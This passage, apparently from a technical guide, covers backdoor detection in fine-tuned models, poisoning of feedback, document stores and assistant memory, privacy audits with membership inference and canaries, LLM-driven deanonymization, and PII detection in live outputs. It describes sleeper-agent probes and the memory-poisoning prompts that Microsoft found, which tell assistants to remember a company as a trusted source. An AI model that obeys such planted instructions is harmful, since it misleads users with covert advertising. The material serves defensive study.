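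### Comparing a model with its original

Many operators use a fine-tuned version of a public model, so they can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which the two differ most. These directions tend to correspond to newly learned behaviours, and a monitor can flag inputs that activate them strongly.

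Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate such directions into ranked lists of words. If someone has trained a model to steer conversations towards whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Their best method put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to read many lists and judge what looks suspicious.

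They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these models as in backdoored ones. The method had detected a phrase the model learned to recognise, which doesn't prove there is a backdoor, so an auditor still has to test whether a suspicious phrase changes the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing weights and comparing outputs fail against different kinds of concealment, and that no single method worked against both.

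### Probes that need no trigger

Detecting when a backdoor activates is a different problem from finding its trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tried to detect activation with linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated new prompts that would activate the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUC above 99%.

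This result is remarkable for a probe built without any examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but there is reason to doubt that it would carry over to other backdoors. The best of 1,000 random probes reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was exceptionally prominent in these models' activations. Anthropic says this may be partly due to how its researchers inserted the backdoors. A probe also requires access to activations, which customers of a commercial model normally lack.

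### Systems that keep learning

Even a perfect scan at launch would not cover what a system takes in later. Operators may retrain a model on users' ratings and corrections, let it look things up in a document store, or give it a memory that keeps facts between conversations. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists human feedback and retrieval among poisoning targets. Poisoning a document store or a memory does not change the model's weights, so scanning the weights would not detect it.

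Operators can keep a provenance record, which shows where each item came from, and check new items before the system uses them:

| What changes | What to record | Check before use | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Account, date and the model version that the user rated | Look for a few accounts pushing in one direction, and compare with trusted reviewers | Remove the source's feedback and retrain from a model that never saw it |
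| Document store | Author, approver, date and a hash of the text | Ask a fixed set of questions with and without the document | Restore an earlier copy of the store |
| Assistant's memory | The conversation and any outside text the assistant was reading | Ask the user to confirm facts that came from outside text | Delete the entry |

Suppose clinicians correct a hospital's risk scores, the corrections are used in the next training run, and one correction in five lowers the score. If a new account submits 12 corrections, the probability that all of them lower the score by chance is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. A doctor on a ward of recovering patients might have good reason to lower every score, so the software should hold the corrections for review instead of deleting them. Limiting the share of feedback from new accounts would be weaker protection if the number of poisoned examples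 matters more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

A single false page in a document store can corrupt an answer if the assistant retrieves it for the right question. The page does not need to contain instructions, unlike the planted text in a prompt injection. A page that gives ten times the correct dose of a drug looks like any other guideline. Testing the assistant with a fixed set of questions about common drugs could catch the error before the page goes live. If the page gets through, the provenance record lets an investigator find everything else the same person added, and a log of retrieved pages shows which answers relied on it. However, the provenance record does not show whether a page is accurate, and a page uploaded from a stolen account will appear to come from the account's owner.

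### Recommendations planted in memory

Companies have already tried to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026), which calls this AI recommendation poisoning, reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Most were embedded in buttons or links offering to summarise a page with AI. A user who clicked would get the summary, but the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and included health and financial services and one security vendor.

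The figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the recommendation. It says that success varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours that people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. But the review covered only links in email, so it would have missed buttons that people clicked while browsing.

Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, chat messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". A match in the click records shows that a user was exposed, but not that the assistant's memory changed. Someone has to check the saved memories to find out, and most assistants let users view and delete them. Planted memories would be much easier to identify if assistants stored the source of each memory, because few people will remember a button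 they clicked weeks earlier.

### Comparing versions and going back

Before replacing a model with a retrained version, an operator can run both on the same test set and count the individual answers that changed, as well as comparing overall accuracy. Suppose the test has 10,000 cases, and the new version gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. If the operator had tested the versions on separate samples of that size, a difference of 20 cases would be about 0.65 standard deviations at 95% accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. When both versions are tested on the same cases, only the 60 changed answers affect the comparison. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the standard deviation of the difference would be √60, or about 7.7, so a difference of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations.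 For a medical model, reading the 40 new errors may then show that most involve one drug or one group of patients.

The operator has to keep the test cases out of the training data and should compare each new version with both the previous version and an older trusted one, since small changes can add up. A fixed test set will still miss a backdoor if none of its cases contain the trigger, as the digit model's accuracy showed. Comparing the weights could help, because an operator who retrains a model always has the previous version as a reference.

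An operator who finds poisoning can roll back to a version from before it began. This is more dependable than trying to train the backdoor out. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind of training made them harder to detect. If the poisoned data remains in the training set, though, the next retraining would bring the problem back. So the operator needs matching copies of the model, its training data, its document store and its settings, along with provenance records that show when the poisoning began. Rolling back also discards whatever the system has learned from honest users since that date, unless the operator can separate their contributions and restore them.

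## How is the risk of re-identifying people from a model measured?

An operator can measure how much outsiders could learn about the people in a model's training data by attacking the model before they do. This test, called a privacy audit, is needed because provenance records show only whose data went into the model. It is easier for the operator than for an outsider because the operator knows which records were in the training data and can check every guess.

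### Five ways to expose one patient

Suppose a clinic that treats only opioid addiction fine-tunes a language model on its patients' files, so that the model can help staff draft letters. One of the patients is Anna. Outsiders could harm her in five ways:

| Harm | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A letter about Anna's back pain | The letter was in the clinic's files |
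| Training data extraction | The opening words of a note about Anna | The rest of the note, which the model writes out word for word |
| Reconstruction | The model and some general knowledge | A copy of Anna's record, better than a guess without the model |
| Attribute inference | Most of Anna's record | A missing detail, such as her methadone dose |
| Linking | An anonymous post in a recovery forum | Anna wrote it |

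Membership inference reveals the diagnosis here, as it would for a model trained only on HIV patients, though it may look like the mildest of the five. An insurer that has the letter about Anna's back pain, which doesn't mention addiction, can learn of her addiction just by finding out that the letter was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates privacy, however many others the attack misses.

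*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes extraction from reconstruction by what counts as success. In extraction, the model itself must produce the text. In reconstruction, the attacker can work out the record by any means, and harm is measured by how much better the attacker's guess is with the model than without it. Linking differs from the other four because the attacker doesn't need a model trained on Anna's data and can use any capable language model.

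Most audits measure membership inference, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes as the most general form of leak.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The simplest membership test therefore flags every record on which the model's error is small, but it works badly because some records are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by estimating how the model would treat one particular record in both cases:

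1. The auditor trains many "shadow models" on random samples of similar data, so that half of them have seen the record and half have not.
2. Each shadow model gives a probability p for the record's correct answer. The auditor converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve and the probabilities do not.
3. The auditor calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of φ separately for the models that saw the record ("in") and those that did not ("out").
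4. The auditor queries the real model and compares how well its φ fits the two curves.

The result is the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the real model assigns a probability of 98% to the correct answer for an unusual record, so φ is about 3.9. The shadow models' average φ is 4 if they were trained on the record and 1 if they were not, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 65, which is strong evidence of membership. For a routine record, the two averages might be 4.2 and 3.9, and the same 98% would give a ratio of 0.95, which is no evidence of membership. People with unusual records are therefore often the easiest to identify.

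Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on small photographs at about six minutes each, which took roughly a day of computing. A version that needs less computing trains only models whose training data excludes the record. Its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full version's at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

An operator who can't train shadow models after every update can instead track the ratio of a model's average error on test data to its average error on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. A jump from 1.2 to 3 after retraining, for example, would warrant a full audit. Because the ratio is based on averages, it can't show which patients are at risk. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, models that generalised better were sometimes easier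 to attack at very low false positive rates.

### Why an attack's average accuracy misleads

An attack that exposes some people can have the same average accuracy as a useless one. For example, two attacks might try to determine which of 10,000 patients were in a model's training data, when half of them were. One identifies ten patients with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, which exposes those ten people. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each patient, which is too close to chance to be useful. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%.

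Carlini and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that auditors should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the simple test based on the model's error was right 59.4% of the time but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An older attack that concentrates on outliers was right 53.5% of the time but identified 2.2% of members at that rate. LiRA was right 63.8% of the time and identified 8.4% of members.

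The strict threshold matters because most people an attacker might ask about were never in the data. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 letters, of which 1,000 are also in the clinic's files, and LiRA works as well on letters as on those photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would correctly flag 84 letters and wrongly flag 99, so fewer than half of the flagged letters would be correct matches. At 0.001%, LiRA's true positive rate on the photographs was 2.2%, so the insurer would get 22 correct matches and about one false match, and could be fairly sure about each patient on the list.

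### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, whereas an audit only measures the success of known attacks. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise to the updates during training. For any two datasets that differ by one record, the probability of any set of outcomes with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and developers set δ close to zero.

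Now take the outcomes that would make an attacker say "Anna's letter was in the data". Their probability is the true positive rate if the letter was there and the false positive rate if it was not, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with δ near zero, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. At ε = 4, the limit is about 5.5%. At ε = 8, it is 298%, which says nothing, since no rate can exceed 100%. (Applying the guarantee to the opposite outcomes gives a limit of 99.97%, which is no practical help.)

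A model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, because the formula describes the worst case. The same guarantee can also be more useful against other harms. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for reconstruction:

probability of success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

where p₀ is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the model. If Anna's file contains a random four-digit code, p₀ is 1 in 10,000. The limit is then about 0.03% at ε = 1 and 23% at ε = 8. That is a weak guarantee, but it is better than none.

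### Do language models reveal who was in their data?

Researchers have disagreed about this for years, partly because they were testing different things. A language model is pretrained on a vast amount of text, often in a single pass, so each document has little effect on the model. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) report that when Duan and colleagues compared documents from the training and test parts of the same collection, existing attacks often did little better than guessing at telling the two apart.

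Many of the more impressive results came from flawed benchmarks that used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. Meeus and colleagues showed that a simple word-counting classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly without using the model. An attack that scores well on such a benchmark may only be detecting newer topics and vocabulary.

This problem also affects tests of commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what those models were trained on. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's text output. The model continues a document's opening several times, and the test measures how closely the continuations match the real text. On one benchmark built from Wikipedia articles of different dates, the test's AUC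 for GPT-3.5 models was at most 0.64, and newer models such as GPT-4o were more resistant. Even 0.64 may be too high because of the difference in dates, a problem Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles.

The weak results left open whether the attacks were poor or there was little to find. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters so that they could run LiRA properly (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They drew members and non-members at random from the same web text, which removes the dating problem. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

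Repeating training data made the models more vulnerable. When a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Longer documents and those used late in training were also easier to identify.

This matters for Anna, because developers often fine-tune a model by passing over a small dataset several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found much more leakage in this setting. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, and looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even there, fine-tuning on a text tends to make its correct tokens more probable. The score is

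EZ = P / N

where P is the sum of all increases in the log-probability of the correct tokens and N is the sum of all decreases. If Anna's letter has changes of +1.6, +0.9, +0.5 and −0.2 at four such tokens, its score is 3.0 / 0.2 = 15. A letter the model never saw might have changes of +0.4, +0.3, −0.5 and −0.4, for a score of about 0.8.

The method detected 14.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The best earlier method detected 1.8%. In a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the new method would correctly identify about 1,400 texts and the earlier one 180, each with about ten false alarms. The new method doesn't need shadow models, but it needs the probabilities of individual tokens.

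How the developer fine-tunes the model makes a large difference. LoRA, a cheaper technique, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Ilić and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on news articles, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Model | Members detected after full fine-tuning | Members detected after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 33.1% | 0.1% |
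| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

They conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than the model's size. Size clearly matters too at this strict threshold, since detection nearly triples between the two GPT-2 models. They tested only one LoRA configuration, so a clinic that uses LoRA still has to audit its own model. It can't rely much on the evidence about pretraining either way.

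### Measuring extraction through an API

An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in a model's training data without being able to extract the text from the model. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to have been in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Even for the most exposed of these, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting a 50-token passage.

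A text can also be easy to extract even if the record containing it barely changed the model. For example, the model would probably have produced a standard sentence such as "return if your symptoms get worse" without Anna's file. Membership tests measure how much a record changed the model, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text at all. Liu and colleagues prove that a low risk of membership inference does not guarantee a low risk of extraction, or vice versa. Differential privacy limits how much a record changes the model, so it does not guarantee a low risk of extraction either. An operator who audits only membership can therefore miss the texts most at risk of extraction.

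Larger models can reproduce a good deal of their training text. Al Sahili and colleagues gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of passages that appeared only once in its training data. With the best settings, it produced the next 50 tokens exactly in 50.7% of cases. The passages came from a benchmark designed for extraction research, so the rate for ordinary text is probably much lower. Using membership tests to choose between candidate continuations improved the results only a little.

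Many businesses use language models only through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text. For this setting, Liu and colleagues define extraction risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A system has "(l, b)-inextractability" if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. This minimum is eight queries at b = 3 and about 4 billion at b = 32.

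To estimate b without sending billions of queries, the auditor runs each protected text through the model once and records the model's rank for each correct token. A token ranked fourth can't have a probability above 1/4, because three others are at least as likely. If the five tokens of a phrase in Anna's note rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the model's chance of writing the whole phrase is at most 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3. The value of b for the whole collection is that of its most exposed passage. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who knows the preceding text and always chooses the best settings.

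Liu and colleagues also tested defences. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 20% of passages from a collection of books were extractable at b = 32. Training the model to follow instructions and avoid reciting text reduced this to 0.4%, and limiting what the API reveals reduced it further, to 0.03%. In a separate test with GPT-2 and company emails, differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε brought limited further gains.

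Some texts that were not in the training data were also easy to extract, so if a model outputs a sentence that appears in Anna's file, an investigator has to check whether it could have come from somewhere else.

### Linking anonymous text to a name

Anna may also write about her recovery under a pseudonym. In the past, identifying her from such posts usually took a skilled investigator many hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can do this automatically.

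The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so that they could check the answers without exposing anyone. In one test, they took people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. In two other tests, they split each Reddit user's history into two artificial accounts, either by community or by date, and tried to match the halves. Language models summarised each account, searched for similar ones, compared the best candidates and estimated how certain each match was. The system could also give no answer.

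The researchers measured precision, the share of proposed matches that were right, and recall, the share of people whom the system matched correctly. At 99% precision, recall was:

| Test | Candidate accounts | Recall with language models | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, split by film community | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
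| Reddit, split by date | 10,000 | about 33% | almost 0% |

The older method adapts a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. The film test was the hardest because the system was given only opinions about films, but people who wrote more were still much easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

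Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent web access and asked it to name 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. They then tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct but could not fully verify this.

These recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Users who link to their own LinkedIn page may not care much about privacy, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Precision can also fall sharply when most of the people an attacker looks for are not among the candidates. If π is the share who are, then

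precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

where TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of people among the candidates whom the system matches to the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people not among them for whom it proposes any match.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This would require an FPIR of about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no false matches among them, the true FPIR could be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence, which would lower precision to about 1.5%. The results for people who do have a match are much better supported.

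An operator can use the same kind of test before publishing redacted transcripts or sharing them with a contractor. The clinic could take files whose patients it knows, redact them as planned, and measure how many names an agent recovers. Such attacks are harder to detect from outside, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block them, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

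### Audits with canaries

An operator can test for leaks without risking a real patient's privacy by planting canaries, which are unique made-up records, in the training data. The clinic might invent a patient with an unusual name and medical history, then test whether the finished model treats that record differently from similar invented records that the clinic left out of the training data. Because the operator chooses at random which invented records to plant, this test avoids the flawed comparison between old and new texts.

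The results also give a minimum value for ε. *ContextLeak* (2025) turns the differential privacy bound around, with δ set to zero:

ε ≥ max{ log(TPR / FPR), log((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

*ContextLeak* covers systems that use a privacy mechanism to protect sensitive examples in a language model's prompt. The auditor runs the system many times, with a canary in about half the runs, and tries to identify those runs from the output. Suppose there are 500 runs with the canary and 500 without, and the auditor flags 100 of the first group and five of the second. The rates are 20% and 1%, so ε appears to be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. With 95% confidence limits on each rate, the minimum falls to about 2.1. If the developer promised ε = 1, the mechanism almost certainly has a fault. A low result would be much weaker evidence that the mechanism works, since a better-designed canary might reveal more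 leakage.

Training 1,000 models takes far more compute than repeating a prompt 1,000 times, so auditors often plant many canaries in a single training run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that canaries in the same run can interfere with each other, which weakens the audit. Choosing canaries that interfere less improved the results, but audits based on many runs remained stronger. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimised images as canaries and obtained minimum values for ε several times higher than earlier ones. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the added noise hides most traces of any record.

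Which canary to use depends on what the operator wants to know. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), strange records tend to reveal the worst case, while realistic ones may better show whether ordinary patients' data is safe. Planting a canary several times tests whether the model leaks secrets that occur in several people's records, such as a family's shared address. The clinic should use both strange and realistic canaries, and keep them out of the systems staff use for treatment.

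### Repeating the audit after an update

An audit describes one version of a model. The clinic's next version may have read the same files again, or a few new patients' files many times. To keep results comparable, the operator can follow the same procedure at each update:

1. Before training, create a new batch of canaries and choose half at random to plant. Keep the rest secret as controls.
2. After training, score both halves with the same test. Set the threshold so that it flags only a small, fixed share of the controls.
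3. Record the share of planted canaries above the threshold, and compare it with the previous version's result.
4. Test the old canaries again. If the operator has removed some of them from the training data, their scores should fall to the level of the controls.
5. Measure extraction separately, through the same interface that customers use.

The number of controls limits how low a false positive rate the audit can measure. With 500 controls, one false alarm is a false positive rate of 0.2%, so the operator can't test a rate of 0.1%. With 10,000 controls, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to ten false alarms. Adding controls is easy because they never enter the training data.

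Small changes between versions may be due to chance. If the test flags 20 of 500 planted canaries in one version and 30 of 500 in the next, the difference is only about 1.5 standard deviations. The operator could plant more canaries or repeat the audit before attributing the change to the update, but should not wait for those results if the model has started to output a canary in full.

Some changes call for a new audit even if the weights stay the same. An API that starts returning token probabilities gives attackers more information, and a new document store may contain personal data that was not in the training data. Audit queries also need a separate account, so that detectors such as PrivMon do not flag them as an attack and filters on live outputs do not hide a leak from the auditor. The operator must also keep these queries out of any logs used for retraining. Otherwise the next model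 will be trained on the controls, and comparing them with the planted canaries will make the model look safer than it is.

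## Can leaks of personal data be caught in live outputs?

An audit estimates how much a model could reveal, but not whether it is revealing anything today. To find that out, the operator has to check the system's replies as they go out. Suppose the clinic opens its assistant to patients as well as staff, and a reply to another patient mentions Anna's methadone dose. The dose could have come from the training data, from a document retrieved at run time or from another user's session, and each source needs a different remedy:

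| Source | How an investigator can tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model gives the same answer in a new session with document retrieval switched off | Filter replies for now, then remove the record and retrain from a model that never saw it |
| Retrieved document | The log shows that the assistant fetched Anna's file for this reply | Correct the access rights or the search index |
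| Another user's session | The dose appears in someone else's recent conversation, and the assistant fetched no file | Switch off the faulty cache or shared memory, then look for other affected users |

Scanning the reply can't show where the data came from, because the text is the same in all three cases. The operator therefore needs a log of the documents and stored conversations that went into each reply. Many alarms will also be false. If Anna types her own phone number and the assistant repeats it in a draft letter, nothing has leaked, so the software should check whether the data appears in the user's messages before raising an alarm.

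### Patterns and names

A pattern matcher, which searches for text in a particular format, works fairly well for email addresses because their format is distinctive. It works badly for numbers, which can mean many different things. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) applied a set of patterns to the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Based on a manual check, it estimated that 77% of the email address matches were genuine, but only 22% of the phone number matches (about 278,000 of 1.28 million).

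Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark the names of people, places and organisations, which have no fixed format. It classifies what a name refers to, but not whether mentioning it could harm anyone. It may therefore flag a fictional character or a famous surgeon, and it cannot determine whether a city, a rare disease and an employer together identify one patient.

Presidio, an open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft, combines both methods. Its best version found 78% of the personal details in maths tutoring sessions, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). Only about a quarter of the passages it flagged were personal, because it mistook numbers in the exercises for identifiers. A clinic could have similar trouble, since its replies are full of doses, dates and test results.

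On another benchmark, *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, while the general language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial identifiers, such as the last digits of a number.

### Detectors that use context

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 could be a credit card number or an order number, and only the surrounding words can settle which. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small detector to use those words. It covers 12 kinds of identifier. They compared it with larger detectors, setting every threshold so that each kind of identifier caused false alarms in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share. At those thresholds, the detectors' recall (their true positive rate)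 on two benchmarks was:

| Identifier | Benchmark | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | AI4Privacy | 97.6% | 68.5% | not compared |
| US social security number | AI4Privacy | 92.3% | 49.4% | not compared |
| Phone number | AI4Privacy | 90.4% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| Phone number | Nemotron | 99.5% | 98.9% | 86.6% |

The false alarm limit is based on real conversations, but the recall figures come from synthetic text. The limit applies separately to each of the 12 kinds of identifier, so the detector could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations if false alarms for different kinds never occurred in the same conversation.

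Recall also depends heavily on what counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel both benchmarks according to written definitions. For the same output on AI4Privacy, their detector's recall for social security numbers was 23.7% under the original labels and 92.3% under the new ones. The original labels include many numbers without any supporting context. For example, one sentence reminds someone to bring their "YV9022888", which is labeled as a passport number. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the removed labels and agreed with the new definitions in about 70% of cases, so the stricter labels are better but still debatable.

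The detector was also much weaker in Hindi and Telugu, where its recall was about 65%, compared with at least 97% in the other six languages. These figures are for card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels included.

OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall for Privacy Filter on a different benchmark. On a specialised task, a little extra training raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%. An operator who installs the filter unchanged may therefore get much worse results than OpenAI's benchmark figures. OpenAI says that human review remains important in medical work.

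### Results on real conversations

The most direct evidence comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), which collected 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. Software first used pattern matching to replace obvious identifiers with placeholders, and a language model then looked for other personal details in context. Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations and judged that 100 contained private disclosures. The detector caught 69 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100, so its recall was 69% and its precision 83%.

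These rates do not apply to the whole collection. A detector that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless conversations would have flagged at least 14% of the total, but this one flagged only 8.1%. The sample must have contained a larger share of difficult cases than the whole collection. Even the experts disagreed on 30 of the 200. The detector tended to miss job titles and employers, and it flagged city names too readily.

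Mollaeefar and colleagues examined only what users wrote, and left out the chatbots' replies because a reply may contain invented examples, such as a sample email address. An output scanner has to tell leaks apart from these examples and from public information that the system is supposed to give out. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a language model searched data sent by real websites for users' personal details, and only 148 of the 1,958 items it flagged were genuine. Most of the false alarms were public information such as company contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore.

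Some of the most damaging replies may contain no identifier. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector on WildChat conversations and separately had GPT-4 label sensitive topics. The detector found no personal data when one user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing. Sexual stories, another common case, can reveal a user's preferences, while the names a detector flags in them may be fictional. Rao and colleagues cite the finding that personal-data detectors mostly miss such content, but they discuss it under human factors rather than security.

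For Anna, a dangerous reply might mention "the school bus driver who started methadone after her second child". The description contains no name or number, but her neighbours would recognise her from it. A language model instructed to look for sensitive content has a better chance of catching this, but costs more per reply. The operator should also scan any reasoning that the system displays or stores, because personal data can appear there too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares four kinds of detector for such data, from simple rules to a language model acting as judge, and measures what each catches and how much delay it adds.

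### Matching replies against the training text

An operator can also check whether a reply copies the training data, whatever the text is about. Searching hundreds of gigabytes for every reply would be too slow, so the software can use a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether a phrase belongs to a stored set.

The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a phrase, the software runs it through several hash functions. Each function picks one position in the row, and the software sets the bit there to 1. To test a phrase from a reply, the software works out its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the phrase is not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is, but other phrases may have set the same bits by coincidence. With n stored phrases, m bits and k hash functions, the probability of such a false match is about

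(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per phrase and seven hash functions, the probability of a false match is 0.8%. A reply of 500 tokens contains 491 overlapping phrases of ten tokens, so it would produce four false matches on average. With 20 bits per phrase and 14 functions, the probability falls to about 0.007%, or one false match in about 30 replies.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind built for the 800-gigabyte Pile. Whenever the model's next token would complete a stored ten-token phrase, the filter makes the model choose another token. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes because it held only phrases that occur more than once, which models are most likely to memorise. Storing every phrase would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. A clinic should store every phrase, since a note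 about Anna may appear only once, and its files are small enough for this to take little storage.

The filter catches every exact copy of a stored phrase, but Ippolito and colleagues found that this gives false assurance. When they blocked exact copies, models often produced copies that a reader would consider almost identical, even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. In unfiltered output, up to twice as many passages counted as memorised when the researchers included close matches. They caution that their measure of closeness is imprecise, and a filter that blocked everything similar to the training text would also block many harmless sentences.

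Matching is also a poor measure of harm. The sentence "Anna takes 100 mg of methadone" may reveal a fact from her file without matching any phrase in it. A standard line of medical advice may match the file exactly, even though it reveals nothing about her.

### Canaries and access rights

The canaries used in audits can also detect leaks in live outputs. The operator invents several patients and puts different ones in the training data, the assistant's document store and the conversations of a test account. Software then searches all replies for their names and record numbers. A match is almost certainly a real leak, and the patient's identity shows which of the three sources it came from.

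A canary alarm can detect only leaks that include a canary. If 10 of the 10,000 records in a document store are canaries, a leak of one random record has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm. For a leak of 500 random records the chance is about 40%, and for 5,000 it is 99.9%. Canaries are therefore useful for detecting bulk leaks, but would probably miss a leak of a single person's record.

The most dependable check for retrieved documents is whether the user has permission to see them, regardless of their wording. Each file has a list of people who may see it, and the software compares the user's identity with this list before the assistant receives the text. Another patient's request for Anna's file would fail whether or not the file contained her name. The check should also apply when the assistant sends data out through a tool.

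Access checks cannot protect facts the model learned in training, because a model's weights have no list of permitted readers. They also fail if the assistant saves a summary of Anna's file without the file's access list. And they will not stop a nurse with access to every file from looking up a neighbour.

### Leaks that no single reply shows

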